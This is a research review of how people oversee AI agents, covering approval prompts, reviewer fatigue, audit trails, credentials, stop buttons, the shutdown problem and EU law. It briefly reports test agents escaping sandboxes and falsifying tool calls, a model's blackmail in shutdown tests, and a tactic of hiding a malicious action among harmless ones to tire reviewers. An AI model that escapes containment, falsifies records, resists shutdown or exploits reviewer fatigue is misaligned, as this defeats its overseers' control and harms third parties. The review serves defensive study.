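After adjusting for the order and type of action, Yan found that user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action. The 14.5-point gap between rules and automatic review is less certain.

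The rules failed because most of them only postponed the decision. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when asked, they usually said yes. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Choosing "ask" was odd for private information, since none of the day's tasks required any. A "never" rule would have blocked two overreaching actions without interfering with any task, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Of the 23 who chose "ask", 17 then let the assistant read their private messages.

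People may have welcomed some of what Yan counted as overreach. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is hard to call a failure of oversight. But about a third of those approving every action also let it read their bank transactions or permanently delete an old timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

Removing the harmless prompts didn't make people any better at judging the rest, at least over 18 actions. Yan's automatic reviewer flagged every overreaching action but left the decision to the user, who often approved it. In Anthropic's auto mode, the reviewer blocks the action. Much of auto mode's advantage in Anthropic's test may come from taking the decision away from the person, not just from interrupting less.

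Yan first assigned people to groups at random but later recruited more for the rules group alone. The gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, in the original random sample of 94, so the late recruits don't explain the result. The bigger limitation is that no real money or files were at stake and the session lasted about 11 minutes. People might write firmer rules after a bad experience.

### Checking the work afterwards

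A manager could skip the approval prompts and check the finished report against the agent's trace, the step-by-step record of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of this approach, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which uses a web browser.

In the first study, people ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and guessed it. Half of the people affected noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent's trace contained the information they needed, but most found it long and repetitive.

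The second study tested three shorter ways of presenting an agent's finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, people caught the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. This reasoning can mislead reviewers, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make one bad guess along the way. The checklist took longest to use, and each presentation was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive.

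The third study compared the old screen with a new one that included the checklist. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new screen and 35 of 48 with the old, which is no real difference. They found errors faster with the new screen, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was higher, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The checklist's green ticks may have reassured people about requirements that the agent had wrongly marked as met.

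Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people in each study, too few to give precise numbers, but their findings fit the approval experiments. People need the details to catch an error, and there are too many to read. There may also be no fixed right answer to check against, because several people changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing what the agent had found.

### When more oversight catches less

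Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. The company could send all 200 to a reviewer, or have software pick out the 20 that look riskiest. If the software is decent, those 20 might include 8 of the harmful ones. A reviewer can check 20 actions carefully, but will approve most of 200 without much thought.

| What the reviewer sees | Harmful actions included | Share she catches | Number caught |
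|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 riskiest, while fresh | 8 | 90% | about 7 |
| All 200 | 10 | 30% | 3 |

The reviewer catches more than twice as many harmful actions when she sees only the tenth that the software picks. To do as well reviewing all 200, she would have to catch 72% of the harmful ones. The advantage depends on how well the software picks. If its 20 picks included only three of the harmful actions, she would catch fewer than three, and reviewing everything would be slightly better. Even when the software picks well, two harmful actions go ahead without her seeing them, so the company needs some other protection against those.

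Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores the same trade-off in a simulation, using 125 actions by coding agents. The imagined reviewer catches everything up to a certain number of reviews, $C$, and then gets steadily worse. After $n$ reviews, the chance of catching a harmful action is

$$r(n) = \max\bigl(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ n - C)\bigr)$$

With $C = 25$, the reviewer's accuracy is 100% for the first 25 reviews, falls by two percentage points with each further review, and levels off at 20% after 65. The safest policy was to send 64% of actions for review, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent.

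An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a system that sent 88% of routine actions for review. With the same number, it never succeeded against a system that sent 26%, though enough harmless actions defeat that system too.

No people took part in the simulation, and Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Anthropic's test, published two months later, supplies some of the missing evidence. People did get worse as they saw more prompts, but even at the start they caught only about 17% of harmful actions, far below 100%. At the two measured rates, the fresh reviewer in the example above would catch 1.4 harmful actions and the tired one 0.5. Choosing what to show her still helps, but resting her doesn't fix the larger problem that people paid little attention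 to the prompts from the start.

### Deciding where to put a check

A check is worth making if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost. Write $p$ for the probability that the action is harmful, $L$ for the loss if it goes ahead, $d$ for the chance that the check detects the harm, and $c$ for the cost of the check. The condition is

$$p \times L \times d > c$$

Take a reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions she sees, with each review costing $3 of her time. The other figures are invented:

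| Action | Chance of harm | Loss | Expected saving | Check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email customer accounts outside the company | 1% | $20,000 | $100 | Yes |
| Email a summary to the regional heads | 0.5% | $200 | $0.50 | No |
| Run a database query again | 2% | $1 | $0.01 | No |

The query is the most likely of the three to go wrong but the least worth checking, because a mistake is very easy to fix. The loss $L$ should include only what the company can't recover. This favours requiring approval for irreversible actions, which are rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls on its service for developers appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would stop for approval about four times.

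Under the rule, a cheap program is also preferable to a person for narrow checks, such as comparing an email address with a list. A person is worth paying for when the question needs judgement, such as whether a regional head should see a particular account.

Applying the rule to one action at a time can mislead, though, because $d$ isn't fixed. Each extra request uses up some of the reviewer's attention and makes her less likely to catch the next problem. In the example of the 200 actions, each of the 180 extra checks might look worthwhile on its own, but together they reduce the number of problems she catches from seven to three. So $c$ has to include that lost attention as well as her time.

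Estimating $p$ is harder still. Turan had a model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" one called 87 of the actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Real reviewers may agree more or less than this, but a company will have to decide whose idea of risk to use.

### Keeping reviewers able to judge

A company could also try to raise $d$. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this takes deliberate effort because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which operators practise the work less as an automated system improves, and so are less prepared when it fails. A sales manager who hasn't built a quarterly report in two years may no longer notice that the northern total looks wrong.

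They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train agents on user approval, treating it as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, this training could favour confident, skimmable summaries, which are harder to scrutinise.

Some of their remedies change how the work reaches the reviewer. She might write down what she expects before seeing the agent's figure, so that it doesn't anchor her judgment. Or the agent might finish a logical unit of work and present all of its changes together, which makes sense given how readily Claude Code's users rejected plans. Others concern the job itself: breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and giving the approval to someone who doesn't benefit from saying yes, which rules out the manager who is waiting for the report.

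The most useful idea may be the canary, a known error that the company plants to see whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a single canary shown to 1,053 people. A company that plants a few each month can measure $d$ for its own staff instead of guessing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that this is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge performance.

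Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something to read, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan. Another is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations help only readers who still have the skill and energy to question them, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study supports this. A third is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents.

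They make a stronger case that supervising agents tires reviewers than that it causes a lasting loss of skill. Much of the evidence for loss of skill comes from older kinds of automation or from people writing essays with chatbots. Showing that supervising agents has the same effect would require a study that follows the same reviewers over months.

### Setting the limits beforehand

If people judge single actions badly, their judgement may be more useful before the agent starts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest philosophical account of this approach, called anticipatory oversight. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. Approving each reply would defeat the point of having the agent, while reading a monthly summary would reveal a breach of confidence only after it had happened.

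Their solution is a "normative agenda", a structured set of rules, constraints, values and conditions for calling a person. For the quarterly report, it might work as follows:

1. **Specification.** The manager writes down what the report is for and who may see which accounts. She forbids sending customer names outside the company, and tells the agent to stop if two tables differ by more than 5%.
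2. **Action.** The agent works without interruption unless one of her conditions applies.
3. **Inspection.** She reads the log and the agent's reasons for its choices, then changes the agenda for the next quarter.

The account depends on a distinction between immediate reasons and more distant ones. A self-driving car can brake, merge and give way correctly at every moment and still ignore its passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Someone approving each manoeuvre would see nothing wrong. Similarly, each email the sales agent sends may look fine to a person checking them one by one, even if together they reveal to a supplier which customers are about to leave. An employee picks up these more distant reasons from training and conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that an agent can't be relied on to do so, which is why the manager has to spell them out.

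The agenda keeps a few approval requests. Its stopping conditions determine when somebody has to step in, so the requests come at points the manager chose when she had time to think. Baum and colleagues also hold that she is morally responsible for what the agent does, even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. The law may assign responsibility differently.

Each stage can fail. The manager may forget to mention shared folders. Whoever turns her agenda into settings may block names but leave in customer numbers that identify the same people. The agent may not comply, especially if nothing in the harness enforces the agenda, and the manager may never read the log.

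Yan's study raises a more basic doubt, since most people given the chance to set limits beforehand avoided doing so. Those limits were crude, with one answer covering all spending or all deletion, and people may commit more readily to narrower ones, such as "never pay anyone new more than $50". Yan suggests showing users which actions a rule would send back to them before they choose it. But the failure with private information, where a firm rule would have had no downside, suggests that narrower rules won't be enough for everyone. People also felt equally in control under all three designs, including the one that protected them least. Baum and colleagues discuss the danger of an illusion of control, which a well-written agenda that nobody enforces could easily produce.

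No study has tested anticipatory oversight directly. The nearest evidence comes from tests of runtime policies, in which limits enforced by software stopped most attacks. Researchers or models wrote those limits, so it is still unknown how well an ordinary manager would write them.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the more control a user gives up, the greater the risk to people. They worry most about safety, including loss of life, and about one failure leading to others. If an attacker hijacks an agent and steals private messages, for example, those messages can ruin the user's reputation and identify the next victims.

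They grade systems by how much of a program's course the model determines:

| What the model determines | Who is in control |
|---|---|
| Nothing about what the program does next | The person |
| Which of two paths the program takes | The person decides how each step works, the system decides when it happens |
| Which tool to use, and with what inputs | The person decides what can be done, the system decides how |
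| Whether to continue, and with which step | The person decides what tools exist, the system decides the rest |
| What new code to write and run | The system |

They oppose the bottom row, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They argue that this freedom could let a system override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, which keep some human control and, in their view, balance risk and benefit better.

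*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) has a similar title but defines "fully autonomous" differently, as AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. By that definition, a company could let the sales agent do the whole job, since the manager still sets the goal and can inspect the result. By Mitchell and colleagues' definition, whether it could depends on what the agent's code can reach. This matters because coding agents write and run code all day, and software engineering makes up nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's service for developers.

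One reply is that the benefits of autonomy grow along with the risks, so greater risk doesn't settle the question. Mitchell and colleagues accept that, for some values, more autonomy brings both risks and opportunities. They based their judgement on a review of products and earlier research, and didn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Feng and colleagues are also wary of the highest level but would still allow it in some cases.

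The approval experiments suggest a second reply, that keeping a person in the loop reduces risk only if the person intervenes. A semi-autonomous agent whose user approves 97% of prompts may be fully autonomous in practice. In Anthropic's test, the automatic reviewer was much safer than the human one. Someone could conclude that insisting on human control preserves a formality without reducing risk.

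In a later paper with Passi, Mitchell and Ghosh accept most of the facts behind that objection but draw the opposite conclusion, that developers should design agents around what reviewers can do. People can also control an agent by limiting what it can access. Someone who decides that an agent will never hold the company's bank password keeps more control than someone who approves 200 payments a day. On this view, the argument against full autonomy is mainly an argument for firm limits on an agent's access, and the evidence that people are poor at approving individual actions doesn't undermine it.

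The break-in at Hugging Face supports the worry about code. OpenAI's test agents started in sandboxes, so they were nominally working within predefined constraints, but they wrote and ran code that got them out. A ban on agents that act beyond their constraints would not have covered them when the test began, and by the time it did, they were already on other companies' servers.

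## Can an agent's actions be traced, stopped and undone?

A company can usually trace what an agent did in the company's own systems, but this gets much harder once the agent hands work to other agents or reaches other organisations. The company can usually stop an agent quickly once somebody notices a problem, though noticing can take days. It can undo changes to files and databases that keep earlier versions, but after an email is sent or a password leaks, it can only limit the harm or compensate for it.

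### One email, from permission to complaint

Suppose the sales agent emails the northern region's customer accounts to a mailing list that includes an outside consultant. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, divide the life of such an action into seven stages:

1. **Permission.** The manager asked for a report for the regional heads. The agent's email account can write to anyone, but she never agreed to that.
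2. **Action.** Sending the email is the step that has consequences. The database queries before it only read data.
3. **Trace.** A record links the manager's request, the rule that let the email through, the email itself and the people who received it.
4. **Checkpoint.** The harness pauses before the email goes out, while somebody can still refuse it.
5. **Validation.** A person or program other than the agent compares the mailing list with the staff directory, and can block the email if they don't match.
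6. **Recovery.** The company asks the consultant to delete the file and warns the affected customers.
7. **Contestation.** A customer finds out, identifies the company responsible, and gets somebody to review what happened and put it right.

All seven stages have to cover the same action. A company might require approval for deleting files but not for sending email, or keep a complete record of the email but not let customers see it. The customers are in the weakest position because they never used the agent and may not know it exists. Shi and DiFranzo argue that people like them need a way to identify the action so that they can challenge it without access to the agent's full records.

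### What 63 public documents reveal

Shi and DiFranzo then examined how much of this path an outsider can reconstruct. They read 46 research papers and 17 other documents about agents, mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

| What they looked for | Clearly described | Partly described | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation: which tools and systems the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 |
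| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Checkpoint placement | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| Independence of the validator | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 34 |

The middle column explains much of the pattern: many documents mentioned human review without specifying when it happens, or rollback without specifying which effects it reverses. The coding rules were also fairly strict. Retrying a failed call didn't count as recovery, because it repairs nothing outside the agent, and asking the same model to check its own work didn't automatically count as independent validation. The one clear account of contestability came from a general framework for designing AI that people can challenge, not from a description of a working agent.

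An audit of public documents can't show how often deployed agents have these controls, or whether the controls work. A company may have an excellent complaints process that it never describes in its technical documentation. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents that describe the software around the model in detail, and one person coded them with no second coder to check the results.

The research papers are particularly weak evidence, since appeals have little relevance to a paper introducing a new way for models to use tools. The other 17 documents are a small sample, but it is somewhat reassuring that they show the same pattern, with 11 clear on tools, 9 on traces, and at most one on each of the last four rows.

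### Where the checking goes

Shi and DiFranzo use the audit to support a broader claim, which they call the reduced-supervision paradox. An agent is useful because nobody has to watch each step, but someone or something still has to set its limits beforehand, notice when it departs from them, and judge the result. Either the harness does this work or people have to do it later.

If the harness provides only a log, the manager has to find the mistake herself after the email has gone out, and the customer may have to prove that the agent made a mistake. Shi and DiFranzo warn that good logs can make an agent look accountable even when nobody could have intervened and nobody is obliged to repair the damage.

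This argument is about where the work goes, which the audit doesn't measure. The studies of people checking agents' work give the argument some support, since reviewers often missed errors even when the agent's trace contained the evidence.

### Identifying the agent

The consultant who receives the spreadsheet may not be able to tell from the email that an agent sent it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes addressing this with agent identifiers, which are labels attached to an agent's output, such as a header on an email or on a request to a website. An identifier might show only that some AI agent was involved, or it might specify which one.

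A specific identifier can link to an "agent card" with details such as who built and deployed the agent, who its user is, what permissions it has, and how the underlying model performed in tests. Chan and colleagues give the example of a regulator who receives reports of an agent running financial scams. If the transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can look up the card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

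The company that runs an agent can easily add identifiers because all of the agent's output passes through the company's systems. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own hardware can leave identifiers out, as a scammer would. Identifiers therefore work best for honest companies whose agents make mistakes. Banks and websites could give more people a reason to use identifiers by refusing requests from agents without them.

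### Logs at both ends

Chan and colleagues also propose activity logs, kept both by whoever runs the agent and by the services it uses. The sales company's log would show why the agent chose that mailing list, and the email provider's would show which addresses received the message. An investigator may need both, particularly if the agent has tampered with one, as agents did when they falsified tool calls before the break-in at Hugging Face.

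Kolt points out that developers can build agents to record their own activity automatically, which in some ways makes them easier to trace than employees. A salesperson, for example, doesn't write down every table she looks at.

Some harm appears only months later, so Chan and colleagues think companies may have to keep logs long after an agent has finished. They also warn about privacy, since a full record of an agent that handles someone's correspondence would reveal most of that person's life. They suggest giving each investigator only as many records, and as much detail, as the investigation requires. Shi and DiFranzo similarly recommend separate views for developers, auditors and affected customers, all tied to the same underlying record so that the views can't contradict one another.

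### Credentials that shrink and expire

Companies often give an agent its user's own login, so a log that names a manager's account doesn't show whether she or her agent sent an email. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, attributes this to the design of existing systems. OAuth, the standard behind buttons that let one app use another, assumes that a person is present to consent and that permission passes only once, from the person to the app. Companies that apply it to agents unchanged either let the agent impersonate its user or give it a key with very broad access.

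*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for proving who someone is. The agent would receive its own credential, linked to the person who authorised it and limited to what that person allowed. A service could then tell the manager from her agent and know that the agent was acting for her.

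The limits have to survive when an agent delegates to another agent. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, requires that nobody can pass on more permission than they hold. If $S$ is the set of things each party may do, then

$$S_{\text{manager}} \supseteq S_{\text{report agent}} \supseteq S_{\text{chart agent}}$$

For the quarterly report, that could mean:

| Who holds the permission | May read | May email | Expires |
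|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 40 tables | Anyone | When she leaves the company |
| Report agent | 2 tables | Company addresses | On Friday |
| Chart agent | 1 table | Nobody | In an hour |

If a hidden instruction takes over the chart agent, the attacker can access one table for at most an hour and cannot email the data.

The manager can also revoke a credential early, and anything that depends on it should then stop working. But if the finance department has separately authorised the same chart agent, cutting off the agent would interrupt finance's work too. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent chain of permission remains valid. This is sensible for ordinary changes of access, but in an emergency, revoking the sales department's permission may leave the agent running.

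An agent may not need to hold credentials such as passwords. In some designs, a separate program holds them, checks each of the agent's requests against what the user allowed, and carries out the ones that pass. An attacker who takes over the agent then can't steal the credentials from it, although the agent can still misuse any action the program allows.

These credentials show who authorised an agent, not whether its action was wise. In the sales example, the agent could have a valid credential for emailing that list. Its permission covered company mailing lists, and nobody had noticed that one of them included a consultant.

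### The state of the standards

Companies can already narrow and revoke a single agent's access, but chains of agents remain a problem. *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain trace the authorisation back to the original person. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a formal result that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification for every agent after it.

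In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out a possible project to show how existing standards could apply to agents, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Much of the paper consists of open questions, including how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation in a log that nobody can alter.

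The project would cover agents inside a company and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so it would help OpenAI track its own test agents more than it would help Hugging Face identify them.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November, NCCoE was still inviting comments on the project's scope and feasibility on its page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.) NIST notes that identity systems have had many of the problems people raised for decades, so companies can make progress by applying existing good practice before any new standard arrives. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the temporary credentials issued through OAuth.

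Many other bodies are working on parts of the problem. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists several and finds less direct duplication than one might expect between W3C, which sets standards for the web, and IETF, which sets them for the internet. Governments have the same problem in their own systems. *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports an official saying that US agencies have no unified way to establish an agent's identity.

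### What developers disclose

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected public information about 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. Several of their findings bear on tracing and stopping:

| What the public information showed | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed traces of its actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
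| A stable label and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Web traffic made to look like a person using the Chrome browser | 6 |
| Signed web requests that prove which agent sent them | 1 |

Of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues studied, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 21 of them, they found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that they are dealing with an AI.

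Four agents that could work autonomously had no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms offered only a way to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A sales manager using one of these platforms might have to shut down the company's customer-support agent to stop a different agent working on her report.

Staufer and colleagues also looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, such as test results and sandboxing. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries, though, as in Shi and DiFranzo's audit, the safeguards may still exist. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The figures are nearly a year old, and some of these products have probably changed.

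### What a stop button needs

At its simplest, stopping an agent means the harness blocks its next tool call. European law requires something like a stop button for some AI systems. But a stop button is useful only if somebody knows when to press it and the system is safe once it has stopped.

The need for a recognisable trigger is easy to underestimate. AISI's staff stopped their hacking test within an hour of the alarm, but three days after the attacks began. An alarm also has to lead somewhere. The OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot kept going for up to 15 minutes before the alarm, three more until a person began reviewing it, and 150 after that. At an invented rate of ten tool calls a minute, the agent would have made about

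$$10 \times (15 + 3 + 150) = 1{,}680$$

calls before it stopped. Making the button itself work in one second instead of one minute would have saved ten of them. Deciding beforehand which alarms stop the agent automatically would have saved most of the rest.

The safe state for stopping an agent depends on what it was doing. If it was only reading tables, it can stop at any point. If it was moving customer records between tables, stopping halfway could leave some records in both tables or in neither, so the harness might have to finish or reverse the current operation before halting the agent. Chan and colleagues add that users may hesitate to stop an agent if other systems depend on it or competitors would get ahead.

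Stopping the model doesn't stop everything it started. A program may still be running, a scheduled job may be due at midnight, and another agent may be working on part of the task. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was no reliable method for detecting when an agent had created a sub-agent. Revoking credentials helps because every agent and program that relies on them loses access, including ones nobody knew about, but it can't recall anything they have already sent.

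### When an agent has a reason to resist

A stop button might also have to work on an agent that does better by its own lights if it keeps going. The philosopher Elliott Thornley studied this in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). He asks how to design an agent that meets three conditions:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
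3. It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Unlike the off-switch game, this problem doesn't assume that the agent wants what its user wants.

A simplified version of the argument shows why the conditions conflict. Suppose the sales agent could end up in one of three situations:

- $E$: someone shuts it down early, with half a report
- $L$: it runs to the end and produces a plain report
- $L^+$: it runs to the end and produces a better report

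A competent agent prefers $L^+$ to $L$. If it also prefers $L$ to $E$, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it prefers $E$ to $L$, it has a reason to get the button pressed. To have no reason to interfere, it must be indifferent between early shutdown and each of the other two:

$$E \sim L \quad \text{and} \quad E \sim L^+$$

But if both of these are exactly as good as $E$, they are exactly as good as each other. An agent that meets the second condition this way doesn't care about the quality of the report, so it fails the third.

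The argument assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes or consider them exactly equal, and that its rankings are consistent. Thornley makes the difficulty precise with three theorems. He also shows that more patient agents, which give more weight to the future, will sacrifice more to influence the button.

Thornley proposes dropping the assumption that the agent can compare every pair of options. The agent would prefer a better report to a plain one when both take equally long, but have no preference between shutting down early and late. This differs from indifference because the agent would still have no preference if one of the options were improved. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in small grid worlds to behave roughly this way, which is still far from training a language model to do so.

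The theorems don't show that today's language-model agents will resist shutdown, because such an agent may have no consistent ranking of outcomes and may act quite differently when its context changes. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that even Claude's blackmail in fictional shutdown tests partly reflects stories about dangerous AI.

The theorems show that training an agent to be good at its task won't by itself make it safe to switch off. Developers are training agents to persist through days of work, and the concern grows if this makes them behave more like the patient agents in the proofs. A company can put the switch where the agent's tools can't reach it, but that protection depends on the sandbox containing the agent, and OpenAI's test agents escaped theirs.

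### A file system that can undo an agent's changes

Undoing is most advanced for files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study that collected 290 reports of file damage, also presents a file system called YoloFS, which works as follows:

1. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the real file alone. To the agent, it looks as if the change has happened.
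2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the evidence of what went wrong survives.
4. Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. The user can save the answer as a rule for next time.
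5. At the end, the user reviews all the changes together and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes or approve its own requests.

The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, a program meant to check code for errors deleted two source files. Claude had not been told to look for damage, but it wrote that the deletion "seems unusual for a linting tool" and went back to the earlier snapshot.

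With YoloFS, Claude Code undid the damage in eight of the 11 tasks. In the other three, it treated the damage as part of the job. One command, for example, copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The real files were still intact because the user hadn't yet accepted the changes. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the remaining one.

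Models are usually poor at finding their own mistakes, so eight out of 11 is a good result. Claude probably did well because YoloFS gave it new evidence, a list of what had happened to the files, instead of asking it to reconsider its reasoning.

YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, it cut Claude Code's requests to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, while the success rate stayed about the same (99% with YoloFS, 98% without). OpenAI's Codex did as well without YoloFS, with 100% success and 0.4 requests per task, because it runs commands in a sandbox and asks the user only when a command needs to run outside it.

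These tests have clear limits. The researchers designed both YoloFS and the tasks, and the 11 projects contained at most 41 lines of code each, so a deleted file was easy to notice. A user could have rejected the changes in the three tasks that Claude got wrong, but no people took part, so the tests don't show whether users would have done so. People who approve most of what they see might well accept a deleted folder in a list of 200 changes.

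### Actions that can't be undone

Snapshots work because the company controls every copy of the file. Once an action affects someone else, the options are worse:

| Action | What the company can do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Change a file under snapshot | Restore it completely |
| Delete database records | Restore a backup, perhaps losing later changes |
| Leak a password | Replace the password, though an attacker may already have used it |
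| Make a payment | Cancel it in time, or ask for the money back |
| Cancel a passenger's flight | Rebook if there are seats, or pay compensation |
| Email customer accounts to an outsider | Ask for deletion and warn the customers |

One action can belong in several rows. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a programmer can reverse an agent's change to code, but not the release that other people have already copied or the messages that went out automatically when the code changed. They recommend that companies work out what recovery would involve for each type of action before letting an agent perform it. Actions whose effects are harder to repair should get more independent checking beforehand.

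A company can also delay an action to keep it reversible for longer. If the harness holds the agent's emails in an outbox for ten minutes, anyone who spots the consultant's address in that time can delete the message. This does for email what YoloFS does for files, but it slows the work and helps only if someone or something checks the outbox.

After that, the company can only reduce the harm or compensate people for it. A customer whose accounts reached the consultant can't make them confidential again. She may be able to get a warning, a correction or some money, but only if she finds out about the email and which company's agent sent it.

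## What does the law require, and who answers for harm?

The companies that build and use an AI agent answer for the harm it does, because the agent has no money to pay damages and a fine would not deter it. The law is less settled on what those companies must do before any harm occurs. The European Union has the most detailed rules on overseeing AI systems, but they cover only certain uses and don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, agents are governed mostly by data protection law, financial regulation and ordinary liability law, which mostly developed before agents were widely used.

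### When an agent counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does not define an agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, explain that the Act regulates AI systems whatever their design, and that an agent meets every part of its definition of an AI system. If a company builds an agent on another company's model, the model's provider must document the model and the agent's provider must follow the rules for AI systems. The Act calls the organisation that uses the agent its deployer.

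Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is on a list that includes recruitment, managing workers, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. The same software can therefore be high-risk in one use and not in another. An agent that prepares a quarterly sales report about customers probably isn't high-risk. If the sales manager also has it rank her staff by performance, it may well be high-risk, because the list covers monitoring people at work.

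That request could change her company's legal position too. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that under the amended Act, a business takes over the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

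General-purpose agents are the hardest to classify. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would treat them as high-risk unless the provider explicitly rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer wouldn't be enough if the rest of the material suggested that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

In most cases the provider makes this judgement itself, and no regulator approves the system before it goes on sale. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. That study predates the final Act, but similar doubts remain, such as whether an agent that trains a company's own staff counts as vocational education.

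### What providers and deployers must do

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight and falls on providers. Article 26 covers deployers.

| | Main duties for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Provider (Article 14) | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Build the oversight measures in, or specify measures for the deployer. |
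| Deployer (Article 26) | Follow the provider's instructions. Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. Monitor the system, suspend it if risks appear, and keep its logs for at least six months. |

None of these duties applies yet. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records that on 29 June 2026 the Council gave final approval to delaying them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. One reason was that the technical standards meant to make the Act's general requirements specific were late.

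Other parts of the Act have imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Under the code, providers of the most capable models must test them as agents with tools and assess risks that include loss of control. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. They also find that the code offers little concrete guidance on controlling an agent, such as how an emergency stop should work.

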